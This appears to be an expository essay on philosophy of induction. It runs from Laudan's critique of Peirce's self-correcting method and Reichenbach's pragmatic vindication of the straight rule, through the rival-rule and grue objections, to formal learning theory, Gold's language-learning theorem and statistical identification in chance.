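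So Mayo is right that the power to detect errors is not confined to ratios, and the experiment also helped chemists choose between two rivals. That supports refutation, and it supports comparison where the rivals disagree about a checkable result. It does not support replacement, because Lavoisier could design the experiment only after somebody had proposed both rivals.

Bakalis reports Nicholas Rescher's defence that scientific method corrects itself as a whole even if its parts do not. In Rescher's account, quantitative induction is used to check statistically how well existing theories predict and to find out when they need improvement, and scientific method "at large" then produces the new theories. This division is sensible, but Laudan asked whether scientific method at large will produce better theories, and Rescher assumes that it will. Bakalis objects that the whole can correct itself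 only if each part does. That isn't true in general, since a writer and a proofreader can correct a text together although neither could do it alone. But someone still has to show that the particular combination of methods works.

Isaac Levi reads Peirce as a forerunner of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the modern theory of confidence intervals and statistical tests in the 1930s. If the model of how the data arise is correct, 95% confidence intervals will contain the true value in about 95% of cases, whatever the true values are. It is therefore unfair to call Peirce's result "trivial", because a known success rate is useful in finite samples and does not depend on an endless series. However, Levi's reading defends Peirce's argument only in the area where Laudan concedes that it works.

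Bakalis tries to defend replacement itself, using Peirce's remark that induction corrects its premises. In his example, a chemist believes that a sample is pure table salt. Pure salt melts at about 801 °C and makes a neutral solution with a pH of 7, but this sample melts at 780 °C and its solution has a pH of 8. The chemist concludes that the sample is impure salt. This is a real correction, and further tests can establish how impure the sample is. But she had the idea of impure salt before she began, whereas the chemists who weighed calxes had no comparable idea of oxygen. Bakalis's defense is also limited, since he holds that scientific method can correct itself without converging on the truth and finds Peirce's account of convergence problematic.

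### Goals that nobody can recognise

Laudan later extended his criticism from Peirce's proof to the goal of truth. In *Science and Values* (1984), he argues that a goal is a poor guide if no one can tell when they have reached it or come closer to it. Even if the goal is clear and attainable, people who pursue it have no grounds for thinking that one course of action promotes it better than another. Laudan thought true theories were a goal of this kind. He preferred to say that science aims at solving problems, because scientists can usually check whether a theory solves a given problem.

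But people can rationally pursue some goals that they can't recognise by looking. For example, a card dealer who wants a pack in random order can't tell from the cards whether she has succeeded, because a random pack is equally likely to be in any order. But mathematicians have shown that about seven ordinary riffle shuffles bring a pack of 52 cards close to random, so she has good grounds for shuffling seven times instead of twice. Laudan could answer that she can count the shuffles to tell when she is close.

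The ornithologist has nothing to count, and she will never learn from observation that all ravens are black. She still has a reason to prefer the bold method to the skeptical one, because only the bold method is sure to answer her question. Laudan's argument is therefore too strong if he means that an unrecognisable goal can't guide the choice of a method at all.

The objection is much harder to answer when it concerns current conclusions. A method that gives the answer "not all black" for the first 5,000 ravens and then follows the bold method also converges to the truth. After a thousand black ravens, the two methods give opposite answers, and their convergence gives the ornithologist no reason to prefer either one. The wheat inspector is better off because random sampling lets him say how close his estimate probably is to the true ratio. Laudan's argument about goals is therefore weakest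 against the estimation of ratios, the one case he thought Peirce had proved.

Outside estimation, none of these replies proves replacement, so the core of Laudan's objection stands. But he asked for a method that makes each theory better than the last, which convergence doesn't require. Suppose that chemists could list every theory they regard as possible, that the true theory is on the list, and that the data would eventually contradict each false one. A chemist who always accepts the first theory on the list that the data have not yet contradicted will discard only finitely many theories before she reaches the true one, and she will then keep it. Before that, she may well move from a nearly true theory to a wildly false one. The weakest assumption is that the true theory is on the list, since a chemist in 1750 would have had to include a theory about a gas that nobody had yet thought of.

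Laudan suggested that Peirce could have avoided the problem by holding, as Reichenbach later did, that all legitimate scientific inference reduces to quantitative induction. Peirce would then have had to give up his view that induction only appraises theories and that new ideas come from abduction.

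## Reichenbach's defence of the straight rule

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, adopted a solution that Laudan thought was open to Peirce. He tried to reduce all inference from experience to deduction and one further procedure, the **straight rule**, which is to estimate the long-run frequency of an outcome by its frequency so far. If 60 of the first 100 bulbs from a nursery flower red, a gardener using the rule estimates that 60% will flower red in the long run.

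Reichenbach agreed with Hume that nobody can prove the conclusion of such an inference. But he thought Hume had asked for too much, because a procedure can be the best available means to an end even if nobody knows it will succeed. Herbert Feigl later called this kind of defence a **vindication**. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Feigl contrasted it with validation, which means deriving a rule from a more fundamental principle.

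### The argument

To vindicate a rule, one has to say what it is for. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an extract from his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach says that induction aims to find sequences of events in which the frequency of some outcome approaches a limit. He chose this aim because he thought that a probability is such a limit. He also thought it covered strict laws of nature, as the cases where the limit is 1. This isn't quite right, because a limit of 1 allows infinitely many exceptions. If the 1st, 4th, 9th, 16th and every later square-numbered raven is white and the rest are black, the share of black ravens approaches 1 even though white ones never stop appearing.

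With this aim, the argument has four steps, which Reichenbach restated in *The Theory of Probability* (1949):

1. Either the frequency of red flowers has a limit or it does not.
2. If it has a limit, the gardener's estimates will come as close to it as she likes, provided that she keeps using the straight rule.
3. If it has no limit, no method can find one.
4. So if any method can find the limit, the straight rule can.

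| | The frequency has a limit | The frequency has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Use the straight rule** | The estimates are sure to approach it | There is nothing to find |
| **Use some other method** | The estimates may approach it or miss it | There is nothing to find |

Reichenbach compared induction to operating on a patient with a grave disease. The physician does not know whether the operation will save the patient, but knows that nothing else could, which is enough to justify it. Reichenbach admitted that the physician knows this from past inductions, which a defence of induction can't rely on, so he used the mathematics of limits instead. In a later lecture, *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, he gave the example of Magellan, who had to sail along the American coast if he wanted to find a passage, although he had no assurance that there was one.

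Reichenbach's student Wesley Salmon objected that nature can be more or less uniform, so "uniform or not" is a false choice. Shaffer (2017), in *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, accepts this and reformulates the argument to allow for degrees of uniformity. The original argument still works when applied to a single sequence, since the frequency of red flowers, for example, either has a limit or does not. But a world can be partly uniform, because some of its sequences can have limits while others don't.

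### Why the straight rule finds a limit if there is one

The gardener's estimate is always the share of red flowers so far. If that share has a limit, her estimates will eventually stay within any given margin of it. This follows from the definition of a limit and needs no further proof. Unlike Peirce's wheat inspector, she doesn't need to sample at random.

But the inspector could say how close a sample of 10,000 grains would probably bring him to the true ratio. The gardener can't, because every limit from 0 to 1 is compatible with 60 red flowers in the first 100. For example, if no later bulb flowers red, the limit is 0.

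The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates these corrections using a coin that lands heads, heads, tails, tails. After three flips, someone using the straight rule with a margin of 0.05 assumes that the share of heads will stay within 0.05 of 2/3. The fourth flip lowers the share to 1/2, so she now assumes that it will stay within 0.05 of 1/2. If the share has a limit, only finitely many of these assumptions can be false, which is why Reichenbach called the method self-corrective. Someone who always added 0.1 to the observed share would keep making false assumptions, because her estimates would approach a number 0.1 above the limit.

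For a sequence with no limit, write alternating blocks of 0s and 1s, each twice as long as the one before:

$$0,\; 1\,1,\; 0\,0\,0\,0,\; 1\,1\,1\,1\,1\,1\,1\,1,\; \ldots$$

At the end of every block of 1s, the share of 1s is exactly 2/3. At the end of successive blocks of 0s after the opening one, it is 2/7, 10/31, 42/127 and so on, approaching 1/3. The share therefore keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, though more and more slowly, because each block is twice as long as the last. Since the share has no limit, the straight rule never settles, and no other method can find a limit either.

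### Betting without knowing the odds

The guarantee covers the procedure as a whole, but the gardener wants an estimate now. Reichenbach therefore described her 0.60 as a **posit**, a statement she treats as true without knowing whether it is. A bet that a die will not land on 1 is what he called an appraised posit, because the bettor knows that the chance of winning is 5/6. The gardener doesn't know the chance that 0.60 is close to the limit, so Reichenbach called hers a blind posit. He said that it may be a rather bad one even though it is the best she has.

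She can sometimes appraise a posit with the help of other sequences. Suppose she has already grown thousands of large batches from the same nursery, and in 99% of them about half the bulbs flowered red. She would do better to expect about half from the new batch and attribute the 60 in the first 100 to chance. For this reason, Reichenbach's official statement of the rule applies only if the inquirer knows nothing about how probable the various limits are.

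However, the gardener also used the straight rule to generalise from the batches she had seen to the nursery's batches as a whole. She could appraise that posit by comparing nurseries, but the comparison would require another posit, and eventually she would have nothing left to compare. Reichenbach accepted that the whole system of knowledge is a blind posit.

### Rival rules with the same guarantee

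The physician had ruled out every other treatment, but Reichenbach could not rule out every other rule. Suppose that after $s$ successes in $n$ observations someone estimates the long-run frequency as

$$\frac{s + k/2}{n + k},$$

where $k$ is a fixed positive number. This amounts to pretending that she has already made $k$ observations and that half of them were successes. The difference between this estimate and $s/n$ is never more than $k/(2(n+k))$, which approaches 0 as $n$ grows. If there is a limit, the new rule is therefore sure to find it too.

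Let $k$ be 1,000,000. After 60 red flowers in 100, the rule gives

$$\frac{60 + 500{,}000}{100 + 1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.50001,$$

while the straight rule gives 0.60. If exactly 60% of the flowers continue to be red, the gardener will have to grow nine million before the rival estimate is within 0.01 of 0.60. But the guarantee sets no deadline, so this delay doesn't violate it.

Every positive value of $k$ gives another such rule. We can also get one by adding to the observed frequency any correction that shrinks to zero, or by using any number between 0 and 1 as the estimate for the first million observations and the straight rule afterwards. So whatever estimate the gardener prefers today, some rule with Reichenbach's guarantee gives it.

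Reichenbach knew about these rules and gave two reasons for preferring his own. One was that his rule is easier to handle. But by his own account, this kind of simplicity has no bearing on truth. The choice of rule also matters in practice. If a gardener is offered a bet that costs 55p and returns £1 if the next flower is red, she would probably accept it if she trusts the estimate of 0.60 and refuse it if she trusts 0.50001.

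Reichenbach's other reason was that the straight rule carries the smallest risk, since an arbitrary correction might delay convergence, but a correction might also speed convergence up. If the true limit is 1/2, the rule with $k = 1{,}000{,}000$ is almost exactly right after 100 flowers, while the straight rule is off by 0.10. To say that one rule is less risky than the other, the gardener would need to know which limits are more likely, and she doesn't know this when she makes a blind posit. Reichenbach added that the decision is "not of a great relevance" because all the rules lead to the same value if one continues long enough.

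Briesen gives a different reply in *In Defence of Science*, arguing that the rivals converge only because they gradually turn into the straight rule, so the straight rule is more fundamental. This is true of a rule defined by adding a correction to $s/n$, but it gives the gardener no reason to leave out the correction while it is still large.

### Salmon's attempt to exclude the rivals

In *On Vindicating Induction*, Salmon (1963) argued that the rival rules lead to contradictions. He relied on two requirements that any reasonable rule should meet, whatever the world is like.

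The **normalizing conditions** require the estimated frequencies for a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes to be non-negative and add up to 1. This excludes a rule that adds $1/n$ to every observed frequency. If 60 of 100 flowers were red, such a rule would give 0.61 for red and 0.41 for not red, which add up to 1.02.

The rule with $k = 1{,}000,000$ passes this test as long as the gardener distinguishes only red from not red, since its estimates are then about 0.50001 and 0.49999. Now suppose she notices that 25 of the other 40 flowers are white and 15 are yellow. To make three estimates add up to 1, she has to replace $k/2$ with $k/3$, and the estimate for red becomes

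$$\frac{60 + 333{,}333.3}{1{,}000{,}100} \approx 0.33336.$$

Her estimate for red has dropped by a third, although she has only divided the other flowers into two groups. Salmon's criterion of **linguistic invariance** forbids this, because it requires a rule to give the same estimate for the same evidence, however the evidence is described. The straight rule meets the requirement, since 60 in 100 flowers are red on either description. A defender of the rival rule could declare one list of colours correct, but would then have to explain what makes it correct.

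Even so, the two requirements do not single out the straight rule. In 1968, Ian Hacking pointed out that **symmetry** is also needed, meaning that the order of the observations must not affect the estimate. For example, suppose a rule estimates until the millionth flower that all flowers in the long run will be of the same kind as the first one, and then switches to the straight rule. If the first flower was red, the estimates are 1 for red and 0 for everything else, so they add up to 1. Dividing the other flowers into white and yellow doesn't change the estimate for red. The rule also converges whenever there is a limit. Yet after 60 red flowers in 100, its estimate for red is 1 or 0, depending on the first flower.

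With symmetry added, the straight rule follows. If the gardener describes the 100 flowers so finely that each has its own shade, symmetry and invariance require the estimates for all 100 shades to be equal. An unseen shade must get an estimate of 0, because otherwise the gardener could push the total above 1 by listing enough such shades. So each of the 100 observed shades gets 1/100. Sixty of them are shades of red, so the estimate for red is 60/100.

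It is hard to see how Reichenbach could justify symmetry. Order is irrelevant if the observations are independent random draws, but he meant his argument to work without that assumption. In his later lecture he explicitly included sequences in which an outcome and its absence alternate regularly. Order is the most informative feature of such a sequence, and a rule based only on totals discards it.

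Nelson Goodman's invented predicates make the straight rule give inconsistent estimates. For some future time $t$, an emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone first examines it before $t$, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before $t$. If a hundred emeralds examined before $t$ are all green, they are also all grue. The straight rule therefore estimates a long-run frequency of 1 for both green and grue. These estimates can't both be right if people go on examining emeralds forever, because an emerald first examined at $t$ or later can't be both green and grue. Salmon had rejected rival rules for this kind of inconsistency.

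The convergence guarantee still holds for both "green" and "grue". If emeralds remain green and people examine another 900 after $t$, the share of grue ones falls to 0.1 and continues to fall towards 0 as they examine more. But the guarantee gives no reason before $t$ to trust the estimate for green over the estimate for grue.

Salmon responded by restricting which predicates the rule may be applied to. One might exclude "grue" because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied by introducing "bleen", which swaps green and blue in the definition of grue. Someone who grew up with these two words would define green as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen", so for her the definition of green would mention a time. Goodman preferred predicates that people have often used in past generalisations. But Reichenbach's defenders can't easily adopt this solution, since the vindication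 was supposed to work for someone who has not yet made any inductions.

### The clairvoyant

Reichenbach also considered a clairvoyant who claims to know the limit long before the frequencies have settled. If she is right, the straight rule's estimates will converge to the limit she named, but if she is a fraud, she may never be right. To find out which she is, we have to compare her forecasts with what happens and project her record into the future, which is itself an induction. He concluded that we must use induction to check claims of clairvoyance.

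The physicist and logician Paul Hertz raised a harder case in 1936. The clairvoyant might correctly predict single events in a sequence whose frequencies have no limit. Step 3 of Reichenbach's argument is therefore true if the aim is to find a limit but false if the aim is to predict the future, and Reichenbach had treated these two aims as the same. Briesen considers this the most damaging objection.

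In the sequence of doubling blocks, a predictor can beat the straight rule without clairvoyance. Someone who always predicts that the next symbol will match the last one is wrong only when a new block begins, which happens 19 times in the first 20 blocks (1,048,575 symbols). Someone who uses the straight rule and always predicts whichever symbol has been more frequent so far is wrong for about the first third of every block. Her success rate never settles and swings between about 1/2 and 2/3.

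Reichenbach replied that a world with a reliable clairvoyant is uniform in one respect. Her predictions, each marked right or wrong, form a new sequence. If she is reliable, the share of correct predictions has a high limit, and the straight rule's estimates will converge to it, so an inductivist would learn to trust her.

Reichenbach's reply is correct, but it defends induction about methods of predicting events rather than induction about the events themselves, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws following Brian Skyrms. The reply shows that one can use the straight rule to recognise a good method from its record. It doesn't show that one should use the rule to predict the events, and one shouldn't in a world with a clairvoyant. Creary (1969), in a dissertation also called *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, argued that the reply to Hertz depends on an account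 of prediction that is unacceptable on pragmatic grounds.

Two recent defences start from this distinction. One gives each available method a weight that depends on its past success and combines their predictions. Briesen's defence keeps the straight rule but applies it to methods. He defines a method as reliable if the limiting frequency of its correct predictions is above some threshold, such as 0.8. Reichenbach's argument then works again, because the straight rule will eventually identify a reliable method if there is one to identify. The clairvoyant is no longer a counterexample, because a reliable method now has such a limit by definition.

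That establishes only that one should judge methods by the straight rule. Briesen then applies the rule to the methods people actually use and finds that science has a better record than clairvoyants and faith healers. He argues that this is not circular, because using the rule to judge methods was justified beforehand without appeal to experience.

The problem of rival rules recurs at the second step. If a scientific method has been right 90 times in 100, the straight rule gives an estimate of 0.90 for its long-run success rate, well above the threshold. The rule with $k = 1{,}000{,}000$ gives about 0.50004, so a user of that rule would not yet count the method as reliable. Both estimates will eventually converge to the correct limit. Briesen acknowledges that his proposal works only if someone can solve the problem of rival rules, and that it depends on the long run as much as the original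 did.

The definition of reliability also excludes some methods that most people would want. A method whose success rate swings forever between 0.81 and 0.99 has no limiting success rate, so it doesn't count as reliable. Briesen suggests either accepting this result or requiring only that the success rate eventually stay within a fixed band.

### What a vindication does not show

Shaffer restates Reichenbach's argument in terms of decision theory. In the table above, the straight rule does at least as well as "some other method" in both columns and better in one, because certain success is better than possible success. The straight rule therefore **dominates** the alternative, and one can prefer it without knowing the probability of either column. Shaffer gets the same result from a cautious decision rule that compares the options' worst outcomes and, if those are equal, their next worst.

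But if the other method is the rule with $k = 1{,}000{,}000$, it is just as certain to succeed in the first column, so the two options tie. Shaffer notes that the argument would work equally well if another convergent rule replaced the straight rule. He takes the argument to justify using some inductive rule or other before one has any evidence about which is best.

The table also omits the option of giving no estimate. If a successful estimate is worth 1, no estimate 0 and a misleading one −1, then a gardener who keeps announcing estimates of a frequency that has no limit does worse than one who stays silent, so the straight rule no longer dominates. With these values, she should use the rule only if she thinks there is a better than even chance that a limit exists and the rule will find it in time to be useful. Reichenbach's argument does not show that the chance is this high. Briesen replies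 that people have to make predictions to survive, which is true of food and weather but not of every question a scientist might ask.

Creary raised a further problem about applying the estimate. Even if the gardener knew that the limiting frequency was 0.60, nothing would follow about the next flower, or the next thousand, because any finite run is compatible with any limit. She needs a second rule for getting from long-run frequencies to particular predictions, and Creary argued that Reichenbach had not justified one. The second rule would also require her to know the long-run frequency, whereas the straight rule gives her only a posit about it. Reichenbach had said that a **practical limit** is enough, meaning that the frequencies settle within a number of observations people can make. That makes the aim more useful, but the guarantee then applies only if the frequencies settle that soon,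 and the gardener has no more assurance of this than of a limit in general.

Laurence BonJour, whom Shaffer quotes, complained that Reichenbach gives no reason to think that inductive conclusions are "to any degree likely to be true", and that his position is compatible with the deepest scepticism. Reichenbach would have accepted the first point. He wrote that by advising people to take their chance, he meant only that nobody had proved success impossible, not that it had any particular probability. He also thought that the ordinary belief that induction will succeed has no philosophical justification, but he was glad that people hold it because it leads them to act as he recommended. He suggested that natural selection had favoured animals with such habits of belief.

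If someone wants to find a limiting frequency but has no idea whether there is one, the vindication gives her a reason to choose a rule that is sure to find it if it exists over one that might miss it forever. This rules out always adding 0.1 to the observed frequency, but it allows any estimate from 0 to 1 after 60 red flowers in 100. Salmon (1991), in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, still maintained that the programme could succeed with additional considerations, one of which he found in Reichenbach's own work. Kelly (1991), in *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery*, considered the programme's most important successor to be learning theory, which applies Reichenbach's standard of success with the tools of logic and the theory of computation.

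## Which questions can be settled in the limit

Reichenbach argued that a particular method will find a limiting frequency if one exists. His student Hilary Putnam generalized this into a framework for inductive inference, and, as Schulte notes, the cognitive scientist E. Mark Gold arrived at the same idea independently. Both published the mathematical core in 1965, in papers about computation.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Putnam and Gold considered machines that may change their answers. Such a machine can output "never stops", run the program, and switch to "stops" if the program stops. Its last answer is always right, though an observer may not be able to tell whether the current answer is the last one. Putnam and Gold worked out exactly which questions such machines can answer, which made it possible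 to prove whether a method will eventually reach the right answer.

Gold applied the idea to language learning in 1967, and the philosophers Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly later built an epistemology on it. They ask which methods would reach the right answer, given what the inquirer wants to know and what she assumes, rather than looking for one correct inductive method. They judge maxims the same way. "Keep your theory until the evidence refutes it" is good advice only for questions where following it leads to the truth.

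### Verifiable and refutable hypotheses

A hypothesis is **verifiable** if finite data eventually entail it when it is true, and **refutable** if finite data eventually contradict it when it is false. Both properties depend on the inquirer's background assumptions, because only the worlds she considers possible count.

Suppose a jeweller assumes that the emeralds she examines will either all be green or be green up to some point and blue from then on. "All are green" is then refutable but not verifiable. "The first nine are green and the rest blue" is both refutable and verifiable. If it is true, the blue tenth emerald rules out every alternative, and if it is false, a counterexample turns up by the tenth emerald at the latest. If she drops her assumption and allows colours to switch back, a blue tenth emerald no longer verifies this hypothesis, because the eleventh might be green.

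Refutability in this sense is stricter than Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific claim conflict with some possible observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "the first raven is black and some other raven is not". A white first raven would contradict this claim, so it meets Popper's requirement. But if every raven is black, the claim is false and no finite number of observations will contradict it.

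A hypothesis is verifiable exactly when its negation is refutable. Joining verifiable hypotheses with "or", even infinitely many of them, gives a verifiable hypothesis, because verifying any one of them is enough. "And" preserves verifiability only for finitely many hypotheses. "There is at least one white raven", "there are at least two", "there are at least three" and so on are all verifiable, but together they imply that there are infinitely many white ravens, which no finite set of observations entails. Mathematicians use the same rules to define the open sets of a topological space, so learning theorists can borrow theorems from topology.

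By these definitions, an inquirer can settle a question with certainty at an unknown time if and only if all its possible answers are verifiable. If all the answers are verifiable, she can wait until her data entail one of them. If some answer is not verifiable, then in some world where it is true, her data never entail it, so she could never announce it there without risking error.

### The characterization theorem

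Convergence in the limit requires less. Take a question with finitely many possible answers, or with infinitely many that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Exactly one answer is right in each world that the inquirer considers possible. The theorem says:

**Some method converges to the right answer in every such world if and only if each answer is equivalent to a finite or countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses.**

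A countable disjunction is a possibly endless list of statements joined by "or". The encyclopedia cites Kelly's 1996 book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* for the proof.

Suppose first that each answer is such a disjunction. The inquirer puts the refutable hypotheses from all the answers into a single list, $R_1, R_2, R_3, \ldots$. At each stage she finds the first hypothesis on the list that her data do not contradict, and gives the answer it came from. The chemist used the same strategy with her list of theories. Only finitely many false hypotheses come before the first true one, and the data eventually contradict them all, so the inquirer settles on the answer that the true one came from.

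For the other direction, suppose that a method $\delta$ converges to the right answer in every world considered possible. Take any answer $H$ and let $S_n$ be the hypothesis that $\delta$ outputs $H$ at every stage from $n$ onwards:

$$S_n: \quad \delta(\varepsilon|m) = H \;\text{ for all } m \ge n.$$

If $H$ is right, $\delta$ eventually settles on it, so some $S_n$ is true. Conversely, if some $S_n$ is true, $\delta$ settles on $H$, and since $\delta$ always settles on the right answer, $H$ is right. So $H$ is equivalent to "$S_1$ or $S_2$ or $S_3$ or …". Each $S_n$ is refutable, because if it is false, then $\delta$ outputs something other than $H$ at some stage $m \ge n$, and the first $m$ observations show this. This is enough for the theorem, even though the refutable hypotheses in this half of the proof are about what the method itself will output.

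### Swans with exceptions

Suppose an ornithologist assumes that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite sample contradicts either hypothesis. If she has seen 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either group could be the exceptions.

In this problem, an inquirer who keeps a conjecture until the data refute it can be wrong forever. Suppose she starts with "all but finitely many swans are black" and sees 50 black swans followed by only white ones. She can count each white swan as one more exception, so the data never contradict her conjecture and she never gives it up.

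The theorem shows what to do. "All but finitely many are white" is equivalent to "there are no black swans, or at most 1, or at most 2, …", and each of these is refutable, since a third black swan contradicts "at most 2". The other answer splits up in the same way. She can therefore make the list

$$\text{no black},\;\; \text{no white},\;\; \text{at most 1 black},\;\; \text{at most 1 white},\;\; \text{at most 2 black},\;\; \ldots$$

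and follow the first entry that her data do not contradict. After 50 black swans and 49 white ones, that entry is "at most 49 white", so she answers "black". The next white swan contradicts it, the first surviving entry becomes "at most 50 black", and she switches to "white" at the hundredth swan. In effect she is going with the majority.

The encyclopedia describes a more cautious method, which changes its answer only when more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour. On the same data it switches at the 167th swan, when 117 of 167 are white. Both methods work because there are only finitely many exceptions, so the share of the prevailing colour approaches 1.

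The entries on the list overlap, since a world with one black swan also has at most two. Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets proved in 2015 that one can always use entries that do not overlap, such as "exactly 2 swans are black". This hypothesis is the conjunction of a verifiable one ("at least 2") and a refutable one ("at most 2"). It becomes refutable only once two black swans have appeared, because if there is only one, the data never rule out a second.

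### A question that no method can settle

The swan problem is solvable only because the ornithologist has excluded worlds where both colours keep appearing. Without an assumption like this, she can't even find out whether black swans will keep appearing.

Consider an astronomer who writes 1 for each day on which a radio source bursts and 0 for each quiet day. She wants to know whether there will be infinitely many 1s, and she treats every sequence of 0s and 1s as possible. Let $\delta$ be any method that answers "yes", "no" or "?". An imaginary adversary who knows $\delta$ builds a sequence as follows:

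1. Write 0s until $\delta$ answers "no".
2. Write 1s until $\delta$ answers "yes".
3. Go back to step 1.

Each time, steps 1 and 2 add at least one symbol. There are three ways this can go.

- **The adversary gets stuck in step 1.** The sequence then ends in 0s forever. It has only finitely many 1s, so the right answer is "no", but from that point on $\delta$ never gives it.
- **The adversary gets stuck in step 2.** The sequence ends in 1s forever, so the right answer is "yes", which $\delta$ never gives again.
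- **The adversary never gets stuck.** The sequence contains infinitely many 1s, so the right answer is "yes". But $\delta$ answers "no" infinitely often and never settles.

So $\delta$ fails on the sequence the adversary builds from it. This is a **diagonal argument**, and it holds however sophisticated $\delta$ is and however much it can compute. The adversary is only a way of describing a sequence, and the astronomer has said she considers every sequence possible, so the argument doesn't assume that nature is hostile.

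She can still be sure of settling on the right answer if the bursts eventually stop. Suppose she answers "yes" on each day with a burst and "no" on each quiet day. Once the bursts stop, she answers "no" from then on. If they never stop, she keeps coming back to "yes", though she may never settle on it.

### Where limiting frequencies fall

Kelly arranges hypotheses in a hierarchy by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. Each further alternation weakens the guarantee a method can give. In the table, "settles on" means "converges in the limit to".

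| Form of the hypothesis | Example | What some method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| There is a time when … | Some raven is not black | If it is true, certainty that it is |
| At every time … | All ravens are black | If it is false, certainty that it is |
| There is a time after which, at every time, … | The source bursts only finitely often | Settles on "true" exactly when it is true |
| For every time there is a later one when … | The source bursts infinitely often | Settles on "false" exactly when it is false |
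| For every margin there is a time after which, at every time, … | The share of red flowers approaches 1/2 | A number that approaches 1 exactly when it is true |

Reichenbach's hypotheses belong in the last row of the table because the definition of a limit has the form given there. To produce the number described in that row, the gardener can output 1 minus the gap between the share so far and 1/2. This number approaches 1 if and only if the share approaches 1/2.

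The question remains unsolvable even if she already knows that the share has a limit and asks only whether it is exactly 1/2, although this assumption moves the hypothesis up to the fourth row. An adversary can hold the share near 1/2 until her method outputs "yes", move it to 0.6 and hold it there until the method outputs "no", return it to 1/2 until the method outputs "yes" again, then repeat the cycle with 0.51, 0.501 and so on. If the method never changes its answer after one of these moves, the adversary keeps the share there forever and the method is wrong. If it always changes its answer, the moves away from 1/2 shrink to zero and the limit is 1/2, but the method outputs "no" infinitely often.

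The straight rule's estimates do converge to 1/2 in the same sequence. Estimates can approach a limit even if one can never settle whether a particular number is that limit.

Reichenbach's vindication depends on the share having a limit, but no method can settle whether it does. An adversary can hold the share steady until the method outputs "there is a limit", then swing it between 1/3 and 2/3 until the method outputs "there is none", and repeat this forever.

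### Learning a language from examples

Gold wanted to know how a child could identify a language from the sentences she hears. He treated a language as a set of strings and the learner as a method that guesses a language after each piece of data. He distinguished two kinds of data, which *Behaviorally Correct Learning from Informants* (Mohrin, 2022) defines in modern terms. A **text** presents only strings that belong to the language, each at least once and in any order. An **informant** presents every string and labels it as belonging to the language or not.

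Gold proved that no method can learn from texts if the possible languages include all the finite ones and at least one infinite one. Suppose the infinite language consists of "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on, and an adversary chooses the text. The adversary repeats "a" until the learner guesses the language whose only string is "a". The learner must eventually do so, because "a" repeated forever is a complete text for that language. The adversary then adds "aa" and repeats the two strings until the learner guesses the language containing only those two, then adds "aaa", and so on. The result is a text for the infinite language, but the learner keeps guessing finite ones.

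If only finite languages were possible, the learner could succeed by guessing the set of strings she has heard so far. If even one infinite language is also possible, she loses that guarantee. A text contains only strings that are in the language, so if she guesses too large a language, nothing she hears will contradict her guess.

An informant removes this difficulty. Any wrong guess disagrees with the true language about some string, and the informant eventually presents that string with its label, which refutes the guess. The learner can therefore go down a list of the possible languages and guess the first one that fits the data so far.

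An algorithm must also be able to carry out the check. Gold proved that no algorithm can learn all the functions that are computable for every input, even from a complete series of inputs and outputs. One obstacle is that when a candidate program hasn't yet given an output, the learner can't tell whether it is slow or will run forever. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) shows that an algorithm can learn all these functions if each example comes with a rough upper bound on how long the computation took. The learner can then reject a program that takes too long.

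Gold's theorem about texts became famous in the debate over innate knowledge. Johnson (2004) describes the argument many people have drawn from it. If children receive no information about which sentences are ungrammatical, something else must stop them from settling on too large a language, and that ability would seem to be innate and specific to language. He notes that people disagree about what the theorem shows. It implies that a learner who hears only correct sentences can't be prepared for every language, but whatever narrows the range need not be specific to language, since a general limit on memory or a general preference for simple patterns would narrow it too. Gold also required exact identification from every possible text, including one arranged by an adversary, which is unlike the way most parents talk to their children.

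Relaxing the requirement can make an unsolvable problem solvable. Papazov and Flammarion cite a 2024 paper on large language models in which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that, under broad conditions, a learner who sees only positive examples can learn to generate strings of a language even when she cannot identify it.

### Hypotheses about chance

So far, a single observation could contradict a hypothesis. Even a long sequence of observations may not contradict a claim about probability, since a million tails in a row are logically compatible with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Konstantin Genin and Kelly therefore extended statistical consistency from estimates to hypotheses. A method **identifies the truth in chance** if, for every possible bias $p$, its probability of giving the right answer approaches 1 as the sample grows.

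Suppose the question is whether a coin is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* describes a deliberately bad method that outputs "fair" if the sample contains both heads and tails and "not fair" if all tosses came out the same. For a coin with $p = 0.7$, the chance that the method wrongly outputs "fair" after two tosses is $0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42$. After ten tosses it is about 0.97, so for this coin the method gets worse with more data.

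An ordinary significance test at the 5% level also fails if we take "not significant" to mean "fair". However large the sample, the test wrongly rejects a fair coin about 5% of the time, so its chance of being right about a fair coin stays at about 95%.

To succeed, the statistician has to make the test stricter as the sample grows. She could call the coin fair if the share of heads is within $n^{-1/4}$ of 1/2 after $n$ tosses. This margin shrinks to zero, but more slowly than the standard error, which is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for a fair coin. After 10,000 tosses the margin is 0.1, or twenty standard errors, so she will almost never reject a fair coin, but she will also almost always accept one with $p = 0.55$. She needs more than 160,000 tosses before the margin falls below 0.05 and she becomes more likely to reject that coin than accept it. For a coin with $p = 0.501$ she would need more than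 a trillion, and no single sample size is enough for every biased coin.

Genin and Kelly found necessary and sufficient conditions for this kind of success, which the encyclopedia describes as analogous to those for data without chance. For example, "the coin is not fair" is equivalent to "the coin is off by at least 0.1, or by at least 0.01, or by at least 0.001, …". If one of these claims is false, a large enough sample will very probably show it. This assumes that the tosses are independent and have a constant chance of heads.

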